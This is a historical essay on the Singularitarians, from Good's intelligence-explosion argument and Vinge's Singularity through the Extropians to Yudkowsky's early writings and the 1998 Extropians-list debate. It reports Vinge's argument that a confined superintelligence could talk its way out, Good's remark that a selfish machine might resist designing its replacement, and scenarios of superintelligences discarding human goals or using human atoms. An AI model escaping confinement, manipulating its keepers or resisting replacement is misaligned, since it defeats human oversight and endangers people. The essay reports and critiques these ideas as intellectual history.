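# The Singularitarians and the Early Singularity Institute: From Hastening Superintelligence to Friendly AI

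## The Singularity idea and the transhumanist scene of the early 1990s

The Singularitarians were a small group of transhumanists who came to believe during the 1990s that people should create a smarter-than-human mind as soon as they could, because such a mind could end death and suffering. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. The group used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and whatever follows from it. From 2000, a "Singularitarian" was someone who wanted this and worked to bring it about. That year, three of them founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, to build such a mind. By about 2005, the Institute's aim had shifted from building the mind quickly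 to making sure it would be benevolent, which its staff called Friendly AI.

The idea of the Singularity and its first audience both predated the Singularitarians. The statistician I. J. Good published the central argument in the 1960s, and the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later named the Singularity and predicted when it would happen. The audience gathered around the Extropy Institute, a Californian organisation whose members expected technology to defeat ageing and mostly wanted governments not to interfere.

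### Good's intelligence explosion

Good had been considering the idea for some time before he set it out at length, and his notes refer back to a page in a 1951 statistical journal. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a book of scientific speculations, Good (1962) wrote that he thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for slightly more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected this to lead to an "explosive development in science".

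Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978. His tone was half joking. American and Russian machines meeting at a summit, he wrote, would presumably decide to connect themselves into one, and this was "a possible route to world government". He also noted that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, so its makers should let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling well below gifted humans, though Good thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. The book's editor added in brackets that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make progress on them.

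Three years later the argument had shrunk to a few sentences. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opened with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Most of what follows is a theory of how brains store meaning, because he expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry. The passage that people remember is the one that Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, reproduced for a new generation of readers. Its steps are these:

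1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

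Given the definition, the first three steps are hard to dispute, so the argument depends mainly on the fourth. For an explosion to follow, each round of redesign must improve the design enough to make the next round at least as productive, and nothing else, such as the need for materials or experiments or the difficulty of the problems, can slow the process down. Good gave no argument for this in the passage, and "unquestionably" is much stronger than the "odds on" of 1962.

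The fifth step depends on a condition about the machine's character, which its ability does not guarantee. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), and the collection of Good's sayings on the website organism.earth both end the quotation just before the word "provided". This omits the condition and makes the sentence read as an unconditional promise. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

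### Vinge's Singularity

Vinge, a novelist and a mathematician at San Diego State University, came to the subject through a problem in writing science fiction. According to the *Singularity* entry in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a piece of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*, which he calls "my first in-print fling at the Singularity" in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition as impenetrable as the centre of a black hole. The idea already troubled science-fiction writers, he added, because a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

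The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used the word before Vinge. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as we know them. Vinge acknowledged this precedent, but von Neumann seemed to him to be thinking of ordinary progress that had become very fast. For Vinge, the essential point was that technology creates something smarter than human beings. The Singularitarians used the word in Vinge's sense.

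In March 1993 Vinge presented the full version of the idea at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He forecast that within thirty years people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such forecasts for thirty years, so Vinge gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

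He saw four ways it might happen. Researchers might develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman entity. The interface between a person and a computer might become so intimate that one could reasonably call the user superhumanly intelligent. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. The number of routes was one of his reasons for confidence, since the failure of one would not block the others.

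Vinge used an analogy with evolution to argue that smarter minds would speed up progress. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection can work, with the world itself as the testing ground. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations at much higher speeds would differ from us as much as we differ from the lower animals, and they would presumably create still more intelligent minds on a still shorter timescale. Developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, would then be likely in the next century.

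Vinge had less evidence for the date than for the mechanism. The first three routes depend largely on better computer hardware, and he extrapolated from its steady improvement over a few decades. But nobody knew how much hardware a mind needs. He reported that at a workshop in August 1992, a minority of participants put the largest computers within a factor of a thousand of the human brain, while the majority thought parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believe. If so, the computers of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion. Vinge conceded that if this group was right, there might never be a Singularity. Hardware performance would instead begin to level off in the early 2000s, because designers would be unable to automate their increasingly complex work.

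Vinge thought that if the Singularity could happen, it would. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the research merely ensures that someone else gets there first. He then considered two safeguards. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines physically and using their results only after inspection. In response, Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year of the prisoner's thought takes about half a minute of the masters' time. Over some subjective years, he argued, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set him free. The other safeguard was to build rules into the machine's mind, like the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. Vinge objected that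 rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, and human competition would favour the more dangerous model.

Neither objection is a proof. The prison story depends on the jailers continuing to listen to advice and act on it, and the objection to rules depends on safety always reducing ability. But together they left Vinge with little to recommend. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes and thought it might not be the scariest, given the different ways people treat animals.

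Vinge thought people could still influence how the Singularity began. "We have the freedom to establish initial conditions," he wrote, comparing it to an avalanche that a small thing sets off, though he added that the right nudge might not be clear. He had hoped to find it in what he called intelligence amplification, which uses networks and interfaces to make existing people smarter. This looked easier than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He made modest suggestions, such as mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, better software for groups, and using the internet as a joint human and machine tool. By the end he was no longer sure that this approach was safer than AI. Amplified individuals might form "a rather sinister elite", and humans carry millions of years of evolved aggression, whereas a mind built from scratch might be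 much more benign. He made this last point almost in passing, and he did not pursue its implication that AI could be the safer route or explain how to build such a mind.

### The Extropians

The people most ready to act on a paper like this one already had a magazine, *Extropy*. Max O'Connor, a British graduate student at the University of Southern California, had teamed up with another student there who wrote as T. O. Morrow. According to *The Politics of Transhumanism*, an essay by the sociologist James Hughes, they made "extropy", the opposite of entropy, the central word of their creed. It stood for life extension, growing human powers, expansion into space and order that arises without anyone directing it. O'Connor changed his name to Max More to remind himself always to improve. The magazine's first issue appeared in the late summer of 1988 in an edition of 50 copies, according to *The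 Extropian Creed*, an essay on the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's website.

An e-mail list followed in 1991. Bostrom and Hughes both date the founding of the Extropy Institute to 1992, though the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy* gives 1990. The Institute held its first conference in Sunnyvale, California, in 1994. According to IEET's *The Politics of Transhumanism 2.0*, a later version of Hughes's essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec gave the keynote, on how robots would inevitably supersede humans, and Drexler also spoke. The idea that machines might replace people was therefore familiar in this scene.

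Bostrom, a sympathetic participant, thought the Extropians mailing list was perhaps more important than the conferences. Many people in the mid-1990s first encountered transhumanism there. He counted among its more thoughtful regulars Anders Sandberg, then a neuroscience student in Sweden, Alexander "Sasha" Chislenko, Hal Finney, and Robin Hanson. Hanson, later an economist at George Mason University, criticised Vinge's argument and in 1998 hosted a set of *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* on his website. Bostrom said the quality of the postings varied greatly, but he judged the best to be in some respects far ahead of anything in print.

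The few available figures suggest a small scene. Reboil's wiki entry *Extropy* lists 17 issues of the magazine up to 1996, with J. Storrs Hall and Nick Szabo as the most frequent of the main contributors. In 2001, More recalled that the Institute's paid membership had peaked while the magazine was still in print and had not returned to that level, even though far more people by then knew of the ideas.

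Three hypothetical or unproven technologies came up again and again, and the later arguments about the Singularity take all of them for granted.

Cryonics is the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future medicine can repair and revive them. Robert Ettinger launched the idea in 1962. He reasoned that chemical activity stops at low enough temperatures, so liquid nitrogen could preserve a body for as long as necessary. Two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let their patients thaw, and ice crystals turned out to cause massive cell damage. But two others that opened in the 1970s were still taking patients when Bostrom wrote.

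Molecular nanotechnology, as Drexler described it in *Engines of Creation* (1986), means machines that build objects atom by atom. Coal and diamond differ only in the arrangement of their atoms, so a machine that could place atoms freely could turn one into the other. It could also repair the cells of a frozen body, which is why cryonicists took such an interest, and it could quickly produce vast arsenals of weapons. The Nobel laureate Richard Smalley held that Drexler's non-biological assemblers were impossible. Bostrom thought in 2005 that no published technical critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he noted that little of the billions then being spent on nanotechnology went to anything like Drexler's vision.

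Uploading is the transfer of a human mind to a computer. In Bostrom's description, technicians would scan a brain in enough detail to reconstruct its network of neurons, perhaps by feeding thin slices of it into microscopes, and then run the reconstruction on a powerful computer. If this worked, the mind would continue as software, with its memory and personality intact. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the original person would have survived.

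The Extropians added a politics to these ideas. Hughes traces their early principle of "Spontaneous Order" to the economist Friedrich Hayek and the novelist Ayn Rand, and sums it up as the belief that a market without a state creates a free and dynamic order while government drains life away. In *The Tomorrow People*, an article for the British *Observer*, McClellan (1995) described meeting a charming young man named Jay Prime Positive in a Los Angeles apartment. He was considering what sort of body he would like after his upload. The headline text called the group a "boundlessly optimistic Californian cult" whose members wanted to privatise the oceans and the air. The group's magazine was sometimes more sober. *Extropy n.2* (1993) included Finney on electronic cash as a protection for privacy, Hall on nanocomputers, and Moravec's essay "Pigs in cyberspace".

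### What the scene wanted

More set out what Extropians stood for in *The Extropian Principles*, which he kept revising. Version 3.0 (More, 1998) has seven headings: perpetual progress, self-transformation, practical optimism, intelligent technology, open society, self-direction and rational thinking. More calls humanity "a transitory stage in the evolutionary development of intelligence" and sees something absurd in meekly accepting a natural limit to one's lifespan. The document requires no belief in any particular technology. Artificial intelligence, listed between electronic communications and neuroscience, is the tenth of fifteen developments that More expected to speed up the transformation.

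The revision softened the politics. In June 1998 the Extropy Institute was still sending out a description whose values, taken from version 2.6, included Self-Ownership and Spontaneous Order. Version 3.0 replaced these with self-direction and open society. Max More now allowed for many kinds of social order, including hierarchical ones, as long as individuals could leave, but he ruled out theocracies and authoritarian or totalitarian systems. He remained skeptical of planners, writing that no group of experts can understand and control the endless complexity of an economy. He also wrote that reformers should proceed piecemeal and by consent, since changes to complex systems bring unintended consequences.

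Under Extropian ethics, individuals were to work mainly on improving themselves and to influence others only by example, argument and other voluntary means. Faith in the future, More wrote, means trusting that an external force, "whether God, State, or even extraterrestrials", will solve our problems, and such faith makes people passive. It is not obvious whether a superintelligence that abolishes death on everybody's behalf fits these principles. One could call it a tool, which would make building it the kind of initiative More asked for, but Vinge had denied that such a machine would be anyone's tool.

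In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, published online in 1995, the British utilitarian David Pearce proposed eliminating suffering in animals as well as humans. According to Bostrom, the programme would use drugs in the short term and perhaps genetic engineering later. Pearce wanted to replace the axis of pain and pleasure that now drives behaviour with "gradients of bliss". A creature would still find some states better than others, and so still have reasons to act, but even its worse moments would be good. His standard was the welfare of every being that can feel, whether or not it has chosen to improve itself. Anyone who accepts this standard has a reason for haste that More's principles do not supply, since each year of delay means another year of suffering for creatures who can do nothing about it. Pearce looked to biotechnology, however, and his case did not depend on superintelligence.

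In early 1998 Pearce and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association. They wanted it to include transhumanists of all political views and to make the movement more academically respectable, free of the "cultishness" that critics had seen in some of its earlier gatherings. Its two founding documents were a short Transhumanist Declaration and a long list of questions and answers. Bostrom produced the list with comments from more than fifty people, and More, Pearce and Sandberg all contributed to it. The camps thus overlapped, and much of the argument between them was among people who knew one another. The Association also published a scholarly online journal. It remained loosely organized for its first few years, and by 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries.

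Eliezer Yudkowsky, a largely self-taught American born in 1979, was a teenager when he began posting on the Extropians list. He had read Vinge and wanted the Singularity to come sooner.

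## 1996–1998: the first essays calling for a fast Singularity and the Extropians' replies

Yudkowsky traced his commitment to the Singularity to one sentence in a library book. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams*, Yudkowsky (1998) told the Extropians list that he had grown up with a copy of *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition* and had wanted to upload himself, walk through his favourite fictional worlds, build a planet and explore the galaxy. Then he borrowed Vinge's *True Names*, which said on page 47 that history would reach "a kind of singularity", after which the world would pass beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky first thought "Yes, he's right", and then that he now knew how he would spend the rest of his life.

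A few months later, on 18 November 1996, Yudkowsky (1996), in *Sites*, announced two web essays that he considered of interest to "all humans on the planet Earth". In "Staring into the Singularity" he tried to convey how incomprehensible a smarter-than-human being would be, and why it was futile to discuss life after the Singularity.

The other page, "Algernon's Law", was about improving people. Its title refers to the laboratory mouse whose intelligence is raised by surgery in Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*. The law reads: "Any simple enhancement of the human mind is a net evolutionary disadvantage." Simple changes, such as a larger brain, have had a long time to arise through evolution, and any that helped their owners leave more descendants would have spread. A simple change that people do not already have must therefore have a drawback. Enhancement is still possible, because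 a person may gladly accept a drawback that natural selection would act against. Yudkowsky offered a practical guide to raising human intelligence with the technology of the day, including instructions for producing someone specialised in creative design and causal analysis. In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) still held that one could do this "very easily" by giving more neurons to a particular mental ability. He conceded that his evidence was what he had personally witnessed, and that formal proof would need further experiments.

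Yudkowsky had little patience with people who tried to picture a superintelligence. In December 1996 a correspondent who claimed an IQ of 160 wondered how much patience a machine with an IQ of 1,600 would need to keep from starting Armageddon out of annoyance. In *SI*, Yudkowsky (1996) called this "Hawes Syndrome" and quoted a clergyman named Hawes, who had described heaven as a city 15,000 miles square, with walls 396,000 times higher than the Great Wall of China. The joke makes a good point about judging the unknown by familiar measures, but it leaves open whether a far more capable mind might want to be rid of people. Yudkowsky himself came to take that possibility seriously within two years.

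### The doubling calculation

Yudkowsky's central illustration in "Staring" is a calculation about computer speed. He revised the essay over the years, and the calculation given here comes from the version online in September 1998, which Hanson quoted at length during a debate about the Singularity on the Extropians list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998).

Yudkowsky began with Moore's Law, the observation that computer performance doubles every couple of years. At that rate, he wrote, computers would reach human equivalence in about 2035, and ten years later humans would be a vanishing part of the world's computing power. He called this projection very pessimistic, since it left out what happens when the computers start to do the research:

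1. Human researchers need two years to double the speed of computers.
2. AIs as capable as those researchers take over, and they also need two years of work for the next doubling.
3. They now run on computers that are twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one year on the calendar.
4. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on.

The doubling times add up to 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... years, which never exceeds four. If the AIs start at speed 1, their speed after t years is 4/(4 − t). It reaches 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half, and at four years it has no finite value. Yudkowsky pointed out that mathematicians call such a function a singularity. Exponential growth with a fixed two-year doubling time would have produced only a fourfold increase in four years.

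The arithmetic is correct, so the conclusion depends on the assumptions. One is that every doubling takes the same amount of work. Engineers usually make the easy improvements first, so later doublings may be harder. If each doubling needs k times as much work as the one before, and k is less than 2, the total time is 4/(2 − k) years. That is four years if k is 1 and eight if k is 1.5. If k is 2, the extra difficulty cancels the AIs' extra speed, and each doubling still takes two years, as it did when people did the work. If k is greater than 2, each doubling takes longer than the last.

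The calculation also treats all the work as thinking. A faster mind cannot make a chemical reaction finish sooner, and someone still has to build the factory and test the chips. By the twentieth doubling, the AIs would have about two minutes to design, manufacture and install the next generation of hardware. If each generation needed even three months of building and testing that nobody could shorten, the doubling time would never fall below three months. Speed could still grow by a factor of up to sixteen every year, but it would never become infinite.

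Physical limits also rule out infinite speed, but this weakens the argument less than one might expect. Even if computers could only become a thousand times faster, they would reach that limit after ten doublings, which on the other assumptions would take less than four years. A more basic difficulty is that hardware with the raw power of a brain can't do research until somebody writes the program, and that has to happen before the first doubling.

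Later versions of the essay kept the idea but changed the numbers. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5*, asked what happens "when computer-based AIs are doing the research". A later message to the Extropy Institute's list called the 2035 projection the most famous of its kind, but said that its rate of hardware progress and its estimate of the brain's processing power were both obsolete by then. Papworth (2005), in the blog post *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quoted a later opening that put the date at 2021, where Yudkowsky had added that he would personally like to do it sooner. She compared this forecast to a joke in which the number of Elvis impersonators has grown from 170 to 85,000, so they will make up a third of the world's population by 2019. The joke works because nothing drives the trend, whereas Yudkowsky did propose a driver, the speed of the researchers.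 However, his calculation relied on an assumption about how strongly progress depends on that speed.

### The case for haste

In his 1996 announcement, Yudkowsky gave the practical conclusion of "Staring" as the "Interim Meaning of Life": "Get to the Singularity as fast as possible!" He called it interim because he did not claim to know the real meaning of life. In 1998 he argued more fully that nobody knows whether life has a meaning or what it might be, and that a superintelligence would be far better placed to find out. If nothing has any value, no choice is better than any other, so one can ignore this possibility when deciding what to do. In Yudkowsky's words, it "cancels out of distribution-of-effort calculations". In every other case, he reasoned, the most useful thing a person can do now is help create the mind that will know the answer.

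This is a reason to reach the Singularity but not to hurry, since an answer found in 2100 is as true as one found in 2020. Yudkowsky (1999), in *Dreams of Transcendence*, called the Singularity "the best hope for humanity" and hoped that it would bring freedom from pain and stress, and endless growth for every human being. If it does, the reason to hurry is that any delay prolongs pain that could have ended, and people who die during the delay miss the Singularity altogether.

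That argument works only if the Singularity ends the suffering without killing the people who suffer, and if hurrying does not make their deaths more likely. When he wrote "Staring", Yudkowsky was sure that "the Powers will be ethical", using Vinge's name for superintelligences, and he took this to mean that he would survive and become one of them. In September 1998 he admitted that he had got "large chunks" of the essay wrong. He still expected the Powers to be ethical, but he no longer thought this ruled out their taking people apart for spare atoms. He was willing to accept that his only reward might be a painful death for himself, those he loved and the whole human race.

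He wrote that his dedication was "fairly unaffected" by whether such probabilities were 0% or 90%. He argued that all earlier generations had died and that humanity would certainly have died out in a billion years, so dying while giving birth to something greater might not be so horrible. He asked "Why push it off, even if we could?", since some generation would eventually have to choose between the Singularity and extinction.

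The obvious answer is that a later generation might know how to make the outcome better. Yudkowsky could pass over this answer because he did not think the outcome depended on the builders. He thought that a superintelligence would discard whatever goals people gave it and adopt the correct ones, a claim he developed in "Coding a Transhuman AI". If so, waiting would save no one, whether or not the correct goals required using the atoms in human bodies. His indifference to the odds is at least consistent on that assumption, but without it, the need for care could be a reason to wait.

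### Guesses about life afterwards

In 1996 Yudkowsky called it futile to discuss life after the Singularity, but two years later he wrote a long page about it, "Singularity Analysis", which he subtitled "A Series of Educated Guesses". The page grew out of the collection of comments on Vinge that Hanson hosted, where contributors had 1,500 words each.

Max More raised the objection that interested Yudkowsky most. Unlike most people who doubted Vinge, More had no doubt that people would eventually build a human-level AI, but he saw no reason why it should quickly become vastly superintelligent. Yudkowsky called this "the best objection raised", because one could answer it by looking at how minds and programs work.

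His answer concerned a program he called a seed AI, which starts below human level and improves its own code. Its power is the computing hardware it runs on, and its efficiency is the amount of intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent program can optimise itself better, which makes it more efficient and so more intelligent again. As a simplification, suppose that a gain of one unit of intelligence leads to a further gain of r units, then r², and so on. If r stays below 1, the gains add up to a finite total and the program gets stuck, which Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. If r is 1 or more, the process sustains itself, and the program has reached what he called the Transcend Point. At first the program is limited to existing hardware, at most the whole internet. Once it is intelligent enough to design better circuits or build with nanotechnology, its power starts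 to grow too.

More's question then becomes whether r might fall below 1 near the human level. Yudkowsky thought a bottleneck was more likely earlier, before the program understood its own architecture. He noted that the older program EURISKO had stopped at about this point because it could not program new domains for itself. He expected that an AI that got past this bottleneck and acquired every human ability would already be much more than human, because it would combine those abilities with a computer's speed and precision. He imagined the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with the chess computer Deep Blue. This Kasparov could wonder how to get a queen onto a certain square and examine a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI programmer with a built-in sense for code, comparable to our sight, would have a similar advantage in rewriting itself.

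Yudkowsky then gave a stronger version of More's argument. In it, all humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and "Algernon's Law" implies that evolution has found no simple way to exceed it, so perhaps every mind gets stuck there. He replied that genes direct the wiring of human brains through a process much simpler than human intelligence. Any limit on that process might not apply to a program that can redesign itself. This is a good reason not to infer a universal limit from the human case, though it does not show that a self-improving program would escape every limit. Yudkowsky repeatedly wrote that More "could be right", but his own guess was a bottleneck followed by a sudden jump, which would start below the human level and pass it quickly. He thought an AI might also remain near human level through two or three more doublings of hardware, for ten years at most. He called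 these estimates guesses, and nobody had yet built such a program.

Yudkowsky also collected sixteen "zone barriers", ways in which ordinary people might go on living in the same universe as superintelligences. The term comes from Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, in which advanced thought is possible only at the edges of the galaxy. He gave a moderate probability to only two of the sixteen. In one, superintelligences find a way out of this universe and leave it to humanity. In the other, they conclude that all goals have zero value and stop acting. He gave a low probability to a pact in which superintelligences everywhere reserve a tiny share of their capacity for the species that created them. He thought it "very slightly plausible" that a group with a commanding lead in nanotechnology would confiscate all other advanced technology and declare a thousand-year holiday. He gave the same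 rating to superintelligences with arbitrary goals, including goals that humans had programmed into them, and warned that nobody must try this.

For everyone else, he thought, the outcome depended on whether superintelligences would need atoms or other scarce resources, whether they would consider humans valuable, and whether they would upgrade humans by force. He worked out the combinations:

- If they need resources and do not value humans, everyone dies.
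- If they need resources and do value humans, people either become superintelligences or stay human for ever, whichever is more efficient.
- If they value humans and believe in compulsory upgrades, people become superintelligences.
- If they value humans and leave the choice to them, people live in simulated worlds until they grow up.
- If they neither need resources nor value humans, they probably give people whatever computing capacity they want, or leave them alone.

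He saw excellent arguments on both sides of all three questions, "which arguments change on a monthly basis", and concluded that he had no idea what the answers were. Still, three yes-or-no questions are much more definite than the utter incomprehensibility of 1996.

Yudkowsky still thought that the superintelligences' inner life would be incomprehensible. One of his two reasons, the "complexity barrier", was a reply to Damien Sullivan, another regular on the list. Sullivan had argued that a person with enough paper and time could follow any computation step by step, so nothing computable is beyond human understanding. Yudkowsky replied that carrying out the steps is different from understanding the whole. He asked readers to imagine a process that no machine with fewer than 10¹⁸ internal states could reproduce. A brain with about 10¹⁴ synapses could work through it piece by piece but could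 never hold its overall behaviour in mind.

His "simplicity barrier" is the idea that most facts about human life follow from evolution, large-scale physics, or competition and cooperation between agents. A superintelligence could replace all of these, and everything that depends on them would disappear too. He argued that forecasters are therefore wrong to picture the present world with one or two changes, and that they should be able to justify each feature of the future they predict to a mind that starts with no assumptions.

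### The September 1998 debate

In September 1998 Hanson asked the Extropians list to focus on examining Vinge's version of the idea carefully. He complained that many people saw big, fast change coming, but few agreed on what it was or why they expected it, so no single view received enough criticism. He later put fifteen of the resulting messages on his website.

The plan failed when Vinge answered, in a message that Hanson forwarded on 16 September. Vinge reduced his position to two claims. Superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable" than any before. He called everything else speculation, which he enjoyed but admitted he had no business doing. If he had to bet, he thought the most likely outcome was a "very hard takeoff" from large networks of small computing devices.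 The next most likely was no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of their software. Hanson replied, "O.K. Uncle". He concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge was not willing to defend his dramatic opinions about how soon or how fast. The complaint was fair to the message, in which Vinge gave hardly any reasons for his ranking.

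The critics made more headway against the claim that posthumans would be incomprehensible. People often said that humans could no more understand posthumans than insects can understand humans. Hal Finney accepted the comparison but argued that people might still predict some simple things about posthumans, at the level of detail that matters to people, without coming close to understanding their minds. Insects have no understanding in the human sense, but their instincts contain a rough model of the world. Butterflies avoid large animals, which helps them escape people who want to catch them. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have benefited greatly from humans without knowing anything about human thoughts.

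The comparison is less reassuring given that people also poison insects and build over them. But it shows that a being can be far beyond our understanding and still partly predictable. Yudkowsky came close to the same view in "Singularity Analysis", where he wrote that he might even bet that the superintelligences' visible behaviour would follow a few simple rules. Vinge's phrase "less understandable" is also much weaker than the sentence on page 47 of *True Names* that had converted Yudkowsky.

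Michael Lorrey suggested that the Singularity was a horizon, which recedes as people approach because they grow more intelligent on the way. He added that the list's own internet civilisation must already seem superhumanly incomprehensible to some people alive today. The Australian writer Damien Broderick joked that this was undoubtedly why they used "such awe-struck terms of worship as 'geek' and 'nerd'". On 19 September, Vinge agreed with Lorrey that someone who became superhuman might well see only a horizon, but he objected that the word implies that the same person arrives on the other side. He argued that one could describe an embryo's growth into a child as mere enhancement, but the change is so large that "horizon" seems the wrong word. He expected the coming change to be comparable to the difference between a chimpanzee, or a goldfish, and a human.

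Sullivan thought that the Singularity might already have happened. He pointed out that no single person fully understands a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He argued that language, money, writing and law make firms and markets possible, and that these already produce things no individual could grasp. Linking brains directly would transform individual lives, but at the level of society it would mostly make an existing process more efficient, and an economist might record only a modest rise in output. None of the other selected messages replies to him. His argument is strongest against anyone who takes "superhuman" to mean "beyond what one person can understand". It is weaker against Vinge's claim, because a company still relies on human brains working at human speed.

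Hanson was mainly interested in growth. He took Vinge to be saying that progress speeds up along with the processors that produce it. He objected that over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, progress had accelerated enormously while the processors, human brains, ran at the same speed. Over the last century, he added, computers had become vastly faster without much effect on the rate of progress. Finney answered that many things influence progress, and that there was presumably a threshold below which computers contribute little. He suggested that in a few decades computers would have most of the world's total thinking power, and later perhaps millions of times more than humanity. If they used problem-solving methods as good as ours, the ability to solve problems might grow by a similar factor. Society might then be unable to absorb new ideas as fast as laboratories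 produced them.

Hanson granted the premise but reached a much milder conclusion. If total computing power was what mattered, and it kept growing at its present rate even after it dominated the economy, the economy might double every two years, or grow about 41% a year. That growth would be extraordinary by historical standards but steady, and he was not sure it was as fast as Vinge had in mind. He also wrote that ideas waiting for society to catch up had long been the normal condition of economic growth. Finney's threshold could explain why computers had not mattered much so far, but neither man offered a way to tell where it was.

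On 18 September Hanson turned to the doubling calculation, which he called the closest thing he had seen to "a coherent argument for explosive economic growth". He took it to claim that the time computers take to double in speed depends on how much thinking goes into improving them. He could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant the thinking of all humanity or only that of computer researchers, so he tested both. Against the first reading, he argued that the human population had grown greatly for a long time while computer hardware did not improve at all, and that its tripling since 1930 had not shortened doubling times proportionally. Against the second, he argued that the number of researchers had grown over half a century without a proportional gain in speed, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He added that no one would expect hiring twice as many researchers next year to halve the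 doubling time.

Sullivan instead objected to Yudkowsky's description of the existing rate of improvement as the work of "constant, unenhanced minds". Engineers already used each generation of chips to design the next, and Sullivan doubted that they could have built current chips without the previous ones. The feedback that was supposed to begin with AI was already part of Moore's Law and had produced only steady doubling. He could see computers taking over more of the design work, but saw no reason why the result should be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

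Yudkowsky no longer defended the calculation as a forecast. He wrote that he had intended it as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument in favor of it". In his view, "Recursive Moore's Law" was not a plausible scenario, because nothing justified assuming that the doubling time would stay the same forever or that AIs would have exactly human abilities. It also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to make the real process faster. He still held that once technology can improve intelligence, the rate of progress depends on how much progress has already been made, and this positive feedback speeds progress up enormously.

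This does not answer Sullivan, because positive feedback can produce merely exponential growth, as it does in a savings account. To get an explosion, each gain must make the next one come sooner, which the two critics doubted. Yudkowsky could have partly answered Hanson. Hanson's figures were about the number of researchers, while the calculation was about their speed, and one person who thinks twice as fast avoids the duplication and coordination that slow a team of two. But Yudkowsky did not make this point, and he had no figures of his own. He and Hanson resumed the dispute in 2008. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky later identified the key issue as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a mind gains by using its intelligence to improve itself. Hanson had been asking for something very similar in 1998.

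The discussion ended with two parodies. In one, Yudkowsky retold it in the style of the King James Bible, and each man saw the Singularity in terms of his own profession. Vinge, the mathematician, saw models breaking down, and Hanson, the economist, saw "a rapid but knowable pace". Yudkowsky, who called himself a cognitive engineer, loved intelligence and so exalted the Singularity above everything else. In the other parody, Mitchell Porter announced that he had settled the open questions by flipping a coin.

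In the fifteen messages, no one considered whether hurrying would be right, but Yudkowsky explained in his reply to Hanson why he expected to succeed. Given computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he believed he could have an intelligence of "transhuman technological and scientific capabilities" running within five years. The Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. With much less computing power it might take ten years, but a substantial fraction of the existing internet would be enough. He wrote, "Because I, personally, think I can do it," and allowed that others might be able to do it too, though he could speak only for himself.

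## 1998–1999: the claim that a superintelligence would find the right goals by itself

Yudkowsky wrote "Coding a Transhuman AI" while trying to answer Max More's doubt that a human-level AI would quickly become far more than human. He began by listing the features of a self-improving program that would affect the answer, then decided that the list should be a page of its own. On 7 September 1998 he announced it to the Extropians list as a "fairly massive tome", about half finished at 210 kilobytes (Yudkowsky 1998, in *SITE*). Most of the sections were about how the program would think, and the last two were about its goals. Yudkowsky thought its makers should leave those to the program.

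### A program made of modules

Yudkowsky claimed to have invented the term "seed AI". A seed AI has to understand its own source code, not just have a copy of it, before it can improve it. In his scheme, a mind has to represent a thing, notice facts about it, understand it and finally invent new versions of it.

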